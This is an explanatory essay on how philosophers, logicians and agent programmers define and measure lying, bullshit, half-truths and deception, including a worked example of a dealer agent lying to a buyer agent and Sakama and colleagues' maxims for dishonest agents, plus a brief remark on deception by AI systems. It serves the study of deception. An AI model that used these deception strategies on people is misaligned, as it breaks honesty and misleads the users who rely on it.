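# Defining and measuring lying and deception in multi-agent simulations

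## What a simulation needs from a definition of lying

A multi-agent simulation is a computer program in which many agents act, exchange messages and change in response to them. Researchers use such simulations to study how opinions spread, how reputations form, and what happens to a group when some of its members say things they do not believe. To count the lies in a simulation, or to compare an honest population with a dishonest one, researchers must first give the program a rule for what counts as a lie. Philosophers have proposed such rules since Augustine, but their rules depend on beliefs and intentions. A program can apply them only after researchers decide which stored value represents a belief and which, if any, represents an intention.

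### The four conditions of lying

Not everyone agrees on a definition of lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) presents the most widely accepted one as the traditional definition: to lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, with the intention that the other person believe it to be true. Its four parts are a statement, the speaker's belief that the statement is false, an addressee, and an intention to deceive that addressee.

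A statement needs language or some other sign with a conventional meaning. Nods, Morse code and smoke signals count as statements, but a wig or a faked limp does not, even if it misleads people. Silence can be a lie only if the parties have agreed beforehand what it means. In a 1987 California case, a prospective juror was convicted of perjury for staying silent and keeping his hand down in response to questions, which legally counted as answering no. Similarly, if the agents in a simulation treat a missing reply as a refusal, then not replying is a statement.

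The belief condition depends only on what the speaker believes. Someone who mistakenly reports in good faith that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction has not lied. Some philosophers require less than a belief that the statement is false. Thomas Carson requires only that the speaker think it is probably false, which matters a good deal when a program stores beliefs as degrees of confidence.

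The addressee condition excludes people who listen in. Suppose two men believe the FBI is monitoring their phone call, and one tells the other that the pick-up is at midnight tomorrow, hoping to send the FBI to the wrong place. On the traditional definition, he has not lied to the FBI, because he was not talking to the FBI. A general audience can be an addressee, as with a false tax return or an email to a mailing list, so a message that an agent broadcasts to the whole population meets the condition. The speaker must also believe the addressee is a person, which rules out dogs and robots. Modellers have to drop that clause because every agent in a simulation is a program, but they can keep the underlying requirement that the recipient understands the message and forms beliefs from it.

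The intention condition keeps jokes, novels and polite formulas from counting as lies, but a designer must choose how broad to make it. Suppose a crime boss suspects that one of his henchmen is an informant and tells him, "There are no informants in my organization." The boss intends the henchman to think that the boss believes this, but does not intend him to believe it. On the traditional definition, the boss has tried to deceive but has not lied. Some philosophers have rewritten the condition so that it also covers an intention to deceive about the speaker's own belief. The rewritten condition is harder to implement. An agent with a theory of mind, meaning a model of what other agents believe, want and will infer, can aim to change the hearer's belief about the world. To satisfy the rewritten condition, it must also represent what the hearer believes about the speaker's beliefs.

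### Lying without deception, deception without lying

Deception, on the standard definition, is intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief. Unlike lying, it has to succeed, and it doesn't require a statement. In Kant's example, a man packs a bag as though for a journey in order to catch a thief. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) gives the example of feints in sport, where a player sends an opponent the wrong way without speaking. A person can also deceive by making only true statements that mislead.

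Lies often fail to deceive. Heidenreich's review of definitions for software agents, *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016), describes an estate agent who lies about the quality of a parquet floor to a customer who happens to be a skilled carpenter. The carpenter can judge the floor for himself, so the lie does not deceive him.

A lie can also turn out to be true. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, Pablo Ibbieta, a prisoner of the Fascists in the Spanish Civil War, tells his interrogators that his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding in the cemetery. Ibbieta believes that Gris is with his cousins, but Gris is in the cemetery, and the Fascists arrest him there. Ibbieta lied, yet his interrogators formed a true belief about where Gris was. A program that flags a lie whenever a message disagrees with the facts would miss Ibbieta's lie and would flag every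 honest mistake. A simulation therefore needs to count lies and deceptions separately, and it can't identify either from the truth of the message alone.

The definition of deception is also disputed, and some of the disputes affect how to measure it. Heidenreich adds a requirement that the deceiver supply the evidence from which the victim draws the false conclusion. Suppose an inexperienced estate agent dresses to look experienced, but a customer believes in that experience only because a friend vouched for it. Under this requirement, the agent has not deceived the customer, even though the agent intended the customer to hold that false belief. Many philosophers also count it as deception to keep someone in a false belief that the person would otherwise have given up. The belief stays the same in such cases, so a program that looks only for changes in belief will miss them. There is less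 agreement about whether it is deception to stop someone from acquiring a true belief. Critics say that a person who has no idea what the capital of Estonia is, unlike one who thinks it is Riga, is ignorant rather than deceived.

### Bald-faced lies

The main dispute over the traditional definition concerns its intention condition. In an example from Carson, a student has cheated in an exam, the dean knows it, and the student knows that the dean knows. The dean punishes only those who confess, so the student says, "I didn't cheat." She can hardly intend the dean to believe her, yet her statement sounds like a lie. Carson, Andreas Stokke and several other philosophers conclude that lying does not require an intention to deceive. For Stokke, the student lies because she asserts what she does not believe, and to assert something is to propose that both parties accept it for the purposes of the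 conversation. In *Intentionalism and bald-faced lies*, Harris (2020) responds by imagining that the dean replies that they both know the claim is false, but that he won't punish her without a confession. Neither of them accepts in the conversation that she is innocent, yet she gets everything she wanted. By Stokke's own standard, then, she was not really making an assertion, and if every lie is an assertion, she did not lie. Harris compares some such utterances to court testimony or marriage vows, which take effect under an institution's rules whatever the listeners believe. Krstic (2021) reports a different reply, that bald-faced liars do hope to affect what their listeners believe. For example, a desperate gambler who lies to his wife may hope to make her slightly less confident of the truth.

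Harris does not dispute that the student is a liar in ordinary usage, but he doubts that ordinary usage should decide the matter. He argues that a concept of lying must be useful to the theory that employs it, so different inquiries may need different concepts. This seems the right approach for modellers. A simulation of how false beliefs spread can leave out lies that nobody believes. But the philosopher Jennifer Saul discusses citizens of a totalitarian state who recite praise of the regime that neither they nor their listeners believe. Whether or not these recitals are lies, they are what a simulation of life in such a state would study, and a count that required an intention to deceive would exclude them.

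### Agent-based models

An agent-based model is a simulation in which many programmed agents follow individual rules and the researcher observes the collective result. Gallagher and Bryson (2017), in *Agent-based Modelling*, describe it as a method for examining large-scale effects that come from small-scale behaviour. The method dates back to work on social segregation and cooperation in the 1970s and 1980s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023). Philosophers later applied it to communities of scientists, in which each agent investigates one of several rival hypotheses and passes information to its neighbours in a network. If a misleading early idea spreads too quickly, the whole community may settle on it and stop looking for anything better, even though no agent is programmed to produce that result.

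A parameter is a quantity the modeller sets before a run, such as the probability that an agent lies, while a measured quantity is calculated from the run's results, such as the share of hearers who end up with a false belief. *Summary ODD* (Grimm, 2020) illustrates the difference with a model of tigers in which each female adds squares of land to her territory until they hold enough prey for the month. The modellers specify the prey and this rule, and the structure of the tiger population results from the run.

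An input and a result can both be called the "rate of lying", so it is easy to mistake one for the other. Suppose a modeller makes 10 agents out of 100 lie whenever they speak. If all the agents speak equally often, 10 percent of the statements will be lies, which only restates the input. If the liars come to speak twice as often as the others during the run, lies will make up 20 of every 110 statements, or about 18 percent. That figure is a result, provided that nobody programmed the liars to speak more. Because these programs usually draw random numbers, runs also differ from one another, so modellers repeat them many times and report the spread.

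Researchers often describe agent-based models in a standard format called ODD. Grimm (2020), in *ODD Guidance and Checklists*, warns against stating a model's purpose in undefined terms. Grimm's example is "vulnerability to flooding", which could mean drowning, travel delays or damage to property. "The effect of lying on a community" is just as unclear until the modeller says which variables make a message a lie and which measured quantity is the effect.

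### From conditions to variables

The table below lists the conditions of lying and deception with the variable that a program would need in order to check each one.

| Condition | Where it applies | Variable |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Lying | The message, with its meaning |
| Speaker's belief that it is false | Lying; in deception, the belief concerns whatever the hearer is to conclude | The speaker's belief state at the moment of sending |
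| Addressee | Lying | The recipient |
| Intention that the hearer believe it | Lying on the traditional definition; in deception, the intention concerns whatever the hearer is to conclude | The speaker's goal |
| False belief in the hearer | Deception | The hearer's belief state, and the true state of the simulated world |

The message is harder to supply than it looks, because its meaning can depend on how the agents use it. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* points out that in a signalling game, where a sender observes something and sends a signal to a receiver, the meaning of a signal is just the way it shifts the receiver's probabilities. That shift depends on when senders use the signal. If every car dealer says "sound" of every car, a buyer learns nothing from the word, and it is hard to say what false claim any of the dealers is making. A modeller who wants to speak of lies in such a game has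 to give the signals a meaning that does not depend on how the agents use them.

When the modeller has written the agents, the program stores their beliefs and goals, and the modeller can look them up at any moment, which nobody can do with a human liar. Whether a stored number counts as a belief is then largely up to the modeller. Agents that run on language models are harder, because nobody wrote a belief variable into them. Williams and colleagues call it highly controversial whether even the most advanced AI systems have beliefs, goals and intentions in the sense that the traditional definitions require. They consider a weaker definition, on which a system deceives if it persistently gives misleading answers where users predictably misread them. This definition is easier to apply, but it leaves out the speaker's beliefs and goals.

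### The dealer and the buyer

A credence is a degree of belief written as a probability from 0 to 1. Suppose a used-car dealer has a credence of 0.1 that a certain car is sound. The dealer tells a buyer that the car is sound, and the buyer's credence rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

The story supplies a statement and an addressee. The dealer gives the car a 0.1 chance of being sound and so thinks the claim probably false, which is enough to meet Carson's belief condition. A definition that requires an outright belief that the claim is false also needs a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.2, the dealer's credence in the claim is low enough to count as that belief, but with a cut-off of 0.05 it is not. The traditional definition doesn't specify a cut-off, so the modeller has to choose one.

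The figures include the effect on the buyer, a 0.3 rise in credence, but not the dealer's aim. The dealer may have wanted the buyer to believe the claim, or may have been reciting a script that the garage prescribes for every car, without caring whether anyone believed it. The credences and the sentence are the same in both cases, but only the dealer who wanted to be believed meets the intention condition.

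Whether the dealer deceived the buyer is unsettled for further reasons. The example does not specify whether the car is faulty. If it is, the buyer has moved further from the truth, but if the car is sound, the buyer has moved closer to it and the dealer is in Ibbieta's position. The dealer's statement also may not have caused the rise. If the buyer was reading an inspection report while the dealer talked, the report may account for the whole 0.3. A modeller can test this by running the same encounter again with the dealer silent and everything else unchanged, which is impossible with a real sale. Finally, at 0.8 the buyer still gives the car one chance in five of being faulty, so the modeller needs another cut-off to decide whether the buyer believes the claim. If the car is faulty and the statement caused the rise, a modeller who sets that cut-off at 0.75 will record a false belief, while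 one who sets it at 0.9 will record none from the same run.

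## Lies, bullshit and misleading truths in logic and in agent programs

If a car dealer thinks a car has a one in ten chance of being sound, whether he counts as believing it is faulty depends on the modeller's cut-off for belief. Logicians avoid the cut-off by assuming that an agent either believes a sentence or does not. This simplification lets them write the conditions for lying as a single formula, and programmers have used much the same approach to build agents that lie to one another.

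### Belief and intention as operators

Ordinary propositional logic takes sentences that are true or false, such as "the car is safe", and joins them with "and", "not" and "if". It has no way to separate the car's being safe from somebody's believing that it is safe. Modal logic adds operators, which are symbols that turn one sentence into another. Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, use three of them. With a for the speaker, b for the hearer and p for any sentence, they are:

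- B(a, p): a believes p.
- I(a, p): a intends p to be the case.
- C(a, b, p): a communicates p to b.

Operators can be nested, so I(a, B(b, p)) means that a intends b to believe p. ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and → means "if ... then".

In the logic, an agent believes p if p is true in every possible world that fits the agent's beliefs. A possible world is a complete way that things might be. Suppose a dealer is convinced that a car has bad brakes but has no idea whether its radio works. The brakes are bad in every world that fits the dealer's beliefs, but the radio works in only some of them, so the dealer believes that the brakes are bad and has no belief about whether the radio works. This is why ¬B(a, p), which means that agent a does not believe p, differs from B(a, ¬p), which means that a believes p is false. If a has no opinion about p, only ¬B(a, p) is true.

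Agents in this logic never hold contradictory beliefs, and they always know what they believe, intend and communicate. They also believe every logical consequence of their beliefs, a property called logical omniscience, which Sakama and colleagues admit is unrealistic. Under this assumption, an honest mistake can count as a lie. For example, an accountant might believe every figure in a ledger but, without adding them up, tell an investor that the firm made a profit. If the figures add up to a loss, then in this logic the accountant believes the firm made a loss, so the statement is a lie.

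### Four kinds of dishonesty

Communication is sincere, for Sakama and colleagues, when the speaker believes the statement: C(a, b, p) ∧ B(a, p). Their definition of a lie is:

C(a, b, p) ∧ B(a, ¬p) ∧ I(a, B(b, p))

In the traditional definition of lying, which Sakama and colleagues write in symbols, the speaker tells the hearer that p, believes that p is false, and intends the hearer to believe p. The crime boss who wants his henchman to believe only that the boss believes there are no informants does not satisfy this definition. To cover his case, Sakama and colleagues add a second version, which ends in I(a, B(b, B(a, p))), and a broad definition that covers both.

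Bullshit, in the sense of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, is a statement that someone makes without regard to whether it is true or false. The formula is:

C(a, b, p) ∧ ¬B(a, p) ∧ ¬B(a, ¬p)

In bullshit, the speaker tells the hearer that p without believing either that p is true or that it is false. Sakama and colleagues give the example of a financial consultant, paid by the hour, who advises clients to buy shares without knowing whether that is the best strategy. The consultant only wants to sound expert, so the formula does not include an intention that the client believe the advice. A salesperson on commission who praises a product without knowing its quality does want the customer to believe the praise. For such cases they add I(a, B(b, p)), the speaker's intention that the hearer believe p, and call the result intentional bullshit.

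The formula replaces Frankfurt's indifference with ignorance, and people can have one without the other. A doctor who cares about a diagnosis but cannot decide, and states a best guess as fact, satisfies the formula. Suppose instead that a dealer believes a car is faulty but recites the garage's script without caring what is true or what the buyer thinks. The dealer does not satisfy the formula, and has not lied by the first formula either, because the intention is missing. The statement isn't sincere, so it falls outside every category in the logic.

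Withholding information involves no message:

¬C(a, b, p) ∧ B(a, p) ∧ I(a, ¬B(b, p))

The speaker believes p, does not tell the hearer, and intends the hearer not to believe p. A job applicant who keeps quiet about a criminal record and a householder who won't tell a robber where the valuables are both fit this formula. We judge them differently because an employer may be entitled to the information and a robber is not. The logic has no operator for duties or expectations, so it puts both cases in the same class.

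A half-truth is a case of misleading, in which the speaker uses a statement that he believes to lead the hearer to something that he does not. In Sakama and colleagues' example, John wants to marry Mary and tells her, truthfully, that he has a permanent position at a company. He doesn't mention that the company is almost bankrupt. Let p be "John has a permanent position" and q be "John will have a stable income". The formula is:

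C(a, b, p) ∧ B(a, p) ∧ I(a, B(b, p)) ∧ ¬B(a, B(b, q)) ∧ B(a, B(b, p → q)) ∧ B(a, ¬q) ∧ ¬C(a, b, ¬q) ∧ I(a, B(b, q))

John tells Mary that p, which he believes and intends her to believe. He thinks she takes p to imply q, but he does not think she already believes q. He believes q is false, but he intends her to believe q and does not tell her it is false.

In this logic, any statement that a speaker intends the hearer to believe is either sincere, a lie or intentional bullshit, and never two of these at once. Half-truths count as sincere, so agents who make only sincere statements may still mislead one another often. An agent that tells a half-truth also withholds the fact that its implied conclusion is false. Similarly, an agent that lies that p withholds ¬p, so a program that adds the number of lies to the number of withholdings counts every lie twice.

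The share of lies also depends on how agents divide their claims into messages. Suppose a job applicant who can type but cannot do technical writing claims both skills. If the applicant makes both claims in one message, the combined claim is a lie. If the applicant sends them as two messages, one is a lie and the other is sincere, so the share of lies drops from 100 percent to 50 percent even though the employer hears the same claims.

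Sakama and colleagues also propose maxims for dishonest agents. An agent should prefer a half-truth to withholding information, withholding to bullshit, and bullshit to a lie, whenever the milder option would achieve the same objective. It should also keep its lies small, because a bigger lie takes the hearer's beliefs further from reality and is easier to detect. A programmer could build this ranking into how an agent chooses its messages. But the ranking is based on how far the speaker departs from honest speech, so it is a poor measure of harm to the hearer. For example, a true statement led Mary to her false belief about John's income, but she is no better off than if a lie had done so.

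### A mistake, a double bluff and a piece of cake

In an example from Heidenreich, an estate agent tells a customer that a flat has recently been renovated, sincerely believing this but mistaken. Sakama and colleagues' formula correctly excludes the agent as a liar because it includes a condition on what the speaker believes but none on whether p is true. For the same reason, it classifies Pablo Ibbieta, the prisoner in Sartre's story, as a liar.

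Other formal definitions require the statement to be false. Caminada, in *Truth, Lies and BS*, defines a lie as a statement that the speaker knows is not true, and writes this with a knowledge operator, K, instead of B. In the standard logic of knowledge that he uses, whatever an agent knows is true. Ibbieta's comrade was in the cemetery, so Ibbieta could not have known that he was somewhere else, and on this definition he did not lie. Caminada's *Truth, Lies and Bullshit* uses similar wording, in which the liar knows that the statement is untrue. Heidenreich's review, however, gives Caminada's definition with the belief operator, and on that version Ibbieta did lie.

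For deception, by contrast, the formula is weaker than the verbal definition. In words, Sakama and colleagues require the hearer's belief to be false, but their sketch of a formula for deception by lying requires only that a lies to b that p and that b believes p as a result. Ibbieta's case satisfies the formula because his lie made the interrogators believe p, even though p was true. A modeller who wants the program to match the verbal definition has to add the condition ¬p and check it against the state of the simulated world.

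A double bluff is harder for the logic to classify. Suppose a dealer knows that a buyer distrusts everything he says. The dealer wants to sell a car with bad brakes, so he tells the buyer, "The brakes are bad", and expects the buyer to conclude that they are good. He believes his statement, so the lie formula correctly excludes him. But he meets the definition of sincere communication, which requires only that he say what he believes. He has not told a half-truth, because that requires him to want the buyer to believe the statement. Sakama and colleagues mention double bluffs only in a footnote, and none of their four kinds of dishonesty covers this case.

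Their operators can still describe it as C(a, b, p) ∧ B(a, p) ∧ I(a, B(b, ¬p)). An older definition of deception by Meggle, which Heidenreich reviews, covers the case unchanged. For Meggle, the deceiver intends the hearer to believe something that the deceiver believes is false, sends a message, expects the message to produce that belief, and succeeds. The hearer need not believe the message itself. Heidenreich objects that this definition requires a message, since a person can also deceive by packing a bag. That objection doesn't apply to a simulation in which agents affect one another only by sending messages.

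Suppose someone who has eaten five of a cake's eight pieces says, "I ate a piece of the cake." The statement is true, since anyone who has eaten five pieces has eaten one, but most hearers would conclude that the speaker ate only one. If p is "I ate a piece" and q is "I ate only one piece", this looks like a half-truth. The logic cannot derive the hearer's inference from p to q, so the formula classifies the statement as a half-truth only if the modeller specifies that the speaker expects that inference. Otherwise, the statement counts as sincere communication.

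The philosopher Paul Grice explained such inferences by maxims that people expect one another to follow in conversation. One maxim is to be as informative as the exchange requires. A hearer who assumes the speaker is following it will reason that someone who had eaten more than one piece would have said so. Sakama and colleagues use Grice's maxims to compare their categories. Lies break the maxim against saying what one believes false, bullshit breaks the maxim against speaking without adequate evidence, and withholding and half-truths break the maxim about informativeness. Their logic does not include the hearer's reasoning, though.

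They could not do so just by adding beliefs. Mary infers one fact from another, because people with permanent positions usually have stable incomes, whereas the person who hears about the cake infers something from the speaker's wording. "I ate one or more pieces of the cake" is true exactly when "I ate a piece of the cake" is, yet it does not suggest that the speaker stopped at one. In Sakama and colleagues' logic, logically equivalent sentences can replace each other anywhere, including inside the communication operator, so any formula that makes one of these sentences a half-truth must make the other one too. To distinguish them, a program needs some theory of what a particular wording implies beyond what makes it true.

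### Agents with stored beliefs and goals

A belief-desire-intention agent is a program that keeps explicit records of what it takes to be true, what it wants, and what it has settled on doing. Heidenreich traces the design to the philosopher Michael Bratman and describes it as a repeating cycle in which the agent senses its surroundings, updates its beliefs, uses its desires and intentions to decide what to do, and acts.

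Arcol, a language for messages between agents, let them assert only what they believed. Sakama and colleagues quote a critic who said this made it useless for electronic commerce or negotiation. In *Lies, Bullshit, and Deception in Agent-Oriented Programming Languages*, Panisson, Sarkadi and colleagues (2018) programmed an agent that can lie, bullshit and deceive in a car sale. The agent worked under complete certainty and did not simulate the other agent's reasoning to find the best way to deceive it. Sarkadi and Lewis (2024) later included the same three behaviours in a model of how dishonesty evolves, in *The Triangles of Dishonesty*.

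Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, added simulation and uncertainty. They define deception as the intention to make another agent believe something that the deceiver believes is false, in order to achieve a further goal, so a failed attempt is still deception. Deception succeeds when the other agent reaches a conclusion that the deceiver wanted it to reach and believes is false. The program matches the written definition in not requiring the conclusion to be false in fact.

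Their agents run in Jason, a programming language for belief-desire-intention agents. An agent that hears from a seller that a car is safe stores the belief with its source, as safe(car1)[source(seller)]. The agent's theory of mind consists of further entries, in which believes(b, p) records that agent b believes p, and believes(b, inference(q, p)) records that b would infer q from p. The cake case required the second kind of entry. In a program, as in the logic, the inference is available because somebody wrote it in.

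Jason also distinguishes ignorance from disbelief. An agent can store p, ¬p, or neither, so a researcher can tell intentional bullshit from a lie by looking at the sender's stored beliefs. Sarkadi and colleagues' agents also use negation as failure, a rule that treats anything an agent cannot derive as false. If a modeller applied this rule to speakers' beliefs about their own statements, all bullshit would count as lying, because a speaker with no view on p would automatically believe ¬p.

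### One car sale, step by step

In the 2019 model, a dealer agent called Donald answers questions from a buyer agent called Ivan. Three numbers between 0 and 1 govern the exchange: Ivan's trust in Donald's answers, Donald's communicative skill (here, its skill at reading Ivan's trust), and Donald's confidence in its own model of Ivan's mind. Sarkadi and colleagues took trust and communicative skill from Interpersonal Deception Theory, a theory of how people deceive one another in conversation. They offer no method for calculating any of the three numbers, so the modeller sets them.

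Donald estimates its chance of success by multiplying the three together. Donald's profile sets the minimum estimate for going ahead, which is 0.25 for a reckless deceiver and 0.75 for a cautious one. Ivan's profile sets the minimum trust needed to accept an answer, which is 0.25 if Ivan is credulous and 0.75 if Ivan is sceptical.

At the start of the car sale, Donald believes that the car is not safe and not worth buying, and wants Ivan to believe that it should buy the car. Ivan does not know whether the car is safe but believes that a safe car is worth buying, and Donald knows that Ivan reasons this way. Donald is reckless, Ivan is sceptical, and all three numbers are 0.8. The exchange then goes as follows:

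1. Ivan asks Donald whether the car is safe.
2. Donald simulates the answer "not safe". It adds this answer to its model of Ivan's beliefs and finds that Ivan would not conclude that it should buy.
3. Donald simulates the answer "safe". From this answer and the rule about safe cars, Ivan would conclude that it should buy, which is what Donald wants.
4. Donald estimates its chance of success as 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. This is above the reckless threshold of 0.25.
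5. Donald replies that the car is safe.
6. Ivan's trust of 0.8 is above the sceptical threshold of 0.75, so Ivan stores the belief that the car is safe.
7. Ivan infers that it should buy the car.

Donald has lied by the traditional definition, since it sent a statement it believed false to change what Ivan believes. Strictly, Donald's stored goal concerns the purchase, and Ivan's belief that the car is safe is a means to it. Sakama and colleagues have a separate formula for such cases, the lie with an objective, and illustrate it with a salesperson who claims that a product is high quality so that a customer will buy it. That formula does not require the speaker to intend that the hearer believe the statement itself. For example, a woman who tells a telephone salesperson that she has something on the stove may only want the caller to conclude that she can't talk.

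With different numbers, Ivan can end up with a false belief even though Donald tells the truth. If Donald is cautious and Ivan's trust is only 0.4, Donald's estimate falls to 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.26. This is well below 0.75, so Donald abandons the attempt and truthfully answers that the car is not safe. Ivan is sceptical and distrusts the answer. In this model, an agent that distrusts an answer believes the opposite, so Ivan decides that the car is safe and that it should buy. Sarkadi and colleagues call this unintended deception and conclude that scepticism can harm the sceptic.

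The table below follows from the thresholds and the multiplication. Skill and confidence are at most 1, so Donald's estimate cannot be higher than Ivan's trust.

| Donald | Ivan | Can a deliberate attempt fail? | When does a truthful answer mislead Ivan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Sceptical | No | Trust below 0.75 |
| Cautious | Credulous | No | Trust below 0.25 |
| Reckless | Sceptical | Yes, if trust is below 0.75 | Trust below 0.75 and estimate below 0.25 |
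| Reckless | Credulous | No | Trust below 0.25 |

Deliberate deception fails in only one of the four pairings, largely because the arithmetic makes a Donald with poor skill always underestimate how far Ivan trusts it. A real deceiver with poor skill might just as easily overestimate the victim's trust and get caught.

The finding about scepticism also depends on how a distrustful Ivan responds to the answer. If he ignored it and stayed undecided, as a wary buyer might, the truthful answers in the last column would mislead nobody. The word "deception" is also doubtful here, because Donald had abandoned the attempt, and Sarkadi and colleagues themselves hold that an outcome counts as deceptive only if the deceiver reached it by reasoning.

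If Donald had foreseen Ivan's distrust and told the truth because of it, the same conversation would have been a double bluff. Donald cannot plan one, because it always simulates Ivan believing the answer. It accounts for low trust only afterwards, by lowering its estimated chance of success. Sarkadi and colleagues say that Donald would need a deeper theory of mind to exploit sceptics on purpose.

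### Belief, intention and assertion in the programs

The 2019 model uses many probabilities, but none measures how strongly an agent believes the car is safe. Donald simply believes that it is not safe. Ivan forms the same belief whether its trust is 0.76 or 1, and a sceptical Ivan with trust of 0.74 believes the opposite just as firmly. If a dealer thinks the car has a one in ten chance of being safe, the modeller must represent the dealer either as certain that it isn't or as having no opinion. That choice determines whether the dealer's claim that the car is safe counts as a lie or as bullshit.

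Both systems also model intention poorly. In Sakama and colleagues' logic, an agent intends every logical truth and every logical consequence of what it intends, which is far from the ordinary idea of having a purpose. In the Jason program, the intention to deceive is a stored goal that Ivan should reach a certain conclusion. The rule that sends the deceptive answer checks that Ivan lacks the information, that the answer would lead him to the conclusion, and that the estimate is high enough. It does not check whether Donald believes the answer or the conclusion. As Sarkadi and colleagues point out, if Donald had believed the answer, his attempt to deceive would have consisted of telling the truth. An honest dealer who believed that the car was safe and worth buying could send the same reply under the same rule. To find the lies in a run, a researcher must therefore compare each message with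 the sender's stored beliefs. A stored goal also does not establish that the agent spoke because of it, a question that causal definitions of intention address.

Logic and agent programs simplify the statement condition the most. Sakama and colleagues let C(a, b, p) stand for any method by which one agent informs another, with or without language, and in Jason a statement is an entry in an outbox. Philosophers of language usually expect more from an assertion. In John Searle's account of speech acts, which Sakama and colleagues cite, a speaker who asserts something is committed to believing that it is true. Others can hold the speaker to the claim, ask for reasons, and complain if it turns out to be false. Donald faces none of this after answering. Ivan never asks how Donald knows that the car is safe, and no rule in the program would oblige Donald to reply.

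An earlier model, presented in *When is it okay to lie?* by Sklar, Parsons and Davies, does include commitment. Each agent has a commitment store, a public record of the statements it has made and must be ready to defend. Another agent can challenge any entry, and the speaker must then give its reasons. An honest agent may assert only what it can support from its own beliefs and from what the other agent has said. A liar also keeps a private set of false justifications. It may assert p when its real beliefs support ¬p, provided it can use those justifications to build an argument for p. The message still has the form of an ordinary assertion, because labelling it as a lie would give the liar away.

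Lying therefore creates problems for the liar in Sklar and colleagues' model that it doesn't create in the car sale. A challenge can force the liar to defend one falsehood with another, and an unchallenged lie may still contradict something true that the agent wants to say later. The agent has to remember what lies it told to whom, so it keeps a separate set of false justifications for each partner, and a lie lasts until the agent retracts it. Two hearers who talk to each other may still find out that the agent told them opposite things.

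Heidenreich observes that Sklar and colleagues leave out the intention to deceive. In one of their examples, a teacher asserts a wrong answer so that a student will object and explain the right one. Their model counts this as a lie, but the traditional definition does not, because the teacher wants the student to reject what she says. A modeller could distinguish her from the dealer, and still make both answer a challenge, by giving each agent a commitment store and a stored goal for the hearer's beliefs.

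## Degrees of belief and partial lies

A program that stores credences can record that a dealer gives a car a 0.1 chance of being sound, but it still needs a cut-off to decide whether calling the car sound is a lie. Philosophers disagree about where to put the cut-off and whether it should be based on the speaker's credence at all.

### More likely false than true

Thomas Carson's belief condition for lying requires the speaker to think the statement is at least probably false. Marsili (2014), in *Lying as a scalar phenomenon*, objects that "probably" sets an arbitrary threshold. Suppose Erwin asks Niels whether his cat is dead, and Niels answers no despite having a credence of 0.6 that it is. If "probably" means a credence of about 0.75, Niels has not lied, even though he said the opposite of what he was inclined to believe. Carson also considered a looser condition, which only requires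 that the speaker not believe the statement is true. Marsili thinks this is too broad. A politician who tells a journalist that LGBT rights are central to his party, without knowing what "LGBT" stands for, would meet this condition, but he is bullshitting rather than lying.

Marsili's own proposal, the comparative insincerity condition, requires the speaker to believe that the statement is more likely false than true, which means having a credence in it below 0.5. Niels's credence that the cat is alive is 0.4, so he lied. His lie is partial because he is not certain that the statement is false.

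Marsili doubts that anyone can feel the difference between a credence of 0.49 and one of 0.51, so he prefers to leave the boundary vague. A program has to compare a stored number with a cut-off, so it will treat speakers with those two credences differently. It may also lose a distinction that the Jason agents kept. If a modeller gives agents a credence of 0.5 in everything they know nothing about, the program can't distinguish the politician from someone who has weighed the evidence and found it balanced.

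### Damage to the hearer

Krauss (2017), in *Lying, risk and accuracy*, argues that liars are blameworthy because of the risk they impose on their hearers, and that a definition of lying should focus on this risk rather than on the speaker's belief. Krauss compares the traditional belief requirement to a definition of theft that covers only property worth at least $100, which would not explain why taking $40 is any different. If a hearer trusts a liar, the hearer's credences become less accurate, and people with inaccurate credences tend not to get what they want. Krauss calls this loss of accuracy "epistemic damage" and the loss that the speaker foresees "expected epistemic damage".

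Under the resulting worse-off requirement, a speaker lies only if she expects that her statement would do the hearer some epistemic damage if he trusted her. She measures the damage against her own credence, because a rational person takes her own credence to be the most accurate one available. Pablo Ibbieta did his interrogators no actual damage when he accidentally told them where Gris was, but he meets the requirement because he expected to do some.

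Krauss does not choose a formula for inaccuracy. A common one squares the distance between a credence and the truth. If the hearer's credence in p is h, the inaccuracy is (1 − h)² when p is true and h² when p is false. A speaker with credence c in p therefore expects an inaccuracy of

c(1 − h)² + (1 − c)h² = (h − c)² + c(1 − c)

The last term does not depend on the hearer, so if the speaker expects to move the hearer from h₀ to h₁, the expected damage is

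(h₁ − c)² − (h₀ − c)²

In Krauss's main example, a speaker with a credence of 0.51 in p asserts p to a listener whose credence is 0.5, and expects the listener's credence to rise to 0.8. The expected damage is 0.29² − 0.01², or about 0.084. Under Marsili's condition, the speaker has not lied, because she thinks p is slightly more likely to be true than false. Krauss replies that the speaker is blameworthy in exactly the way liars are.

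*Lying, Accuracy, and Credence* (Benton 2018) gives counterexamples in both directions. Suppose a speaker is certain that p is true, knows that the hearer is certain that p is false, and tells the hearer that p is false. The hearer's credence is already as inaccurate as it can be, so the expected damage is zero and the statement is not a lie under the worse-off requirement. If the hearer had given p a credence of 0.1 instead of 0, the same statement would have met the requirement. Such a small difference in the hearer's credence seems unlikely to determine whether the speaker lied.

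In Benton's other counterexample, speaker and hearer both have a credence of 0.8 in p, and the speaker asserts p, expecting the hearer to become slightly more confident. This would move the hearer's credence away from 0.8, so the expected damage is above zero even though the speaker is trying to tell the truth. Krauss offers the requirement only as a necessary condition, so Krauss doesn't have to call this a lie. But Krauss's explanation of blame applies to this speaker just as it does to a liar.

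In *Immoral lies and partial beliefs*, Marsili suggests using insincerity to decide whether a statement is a lie, and expected damage to measure how bad the attempt to deceive was. A modeller who follows this advice would record the speaker's credence separately from the expected change in the hearer.

### Assertion minus belief

Both conditions assume a flat statement such as "the car is sound", but people also say that a car is "perhaps" or "certainly" sound. Marsili, in *Lying and Certainty*, treats insincerity as a gap between the speaker's degree of belief and the degree the words express. If a speaker has a credence of 0.75 in a claim, and "certainly" expresses 1 while "perhaps" expresses 0.5, the gap is 0.25 with either word. We tend to judge the speaker more harshly for saying "certainly", which Marsili attributes to the speaker's stronger commitment to the claim.

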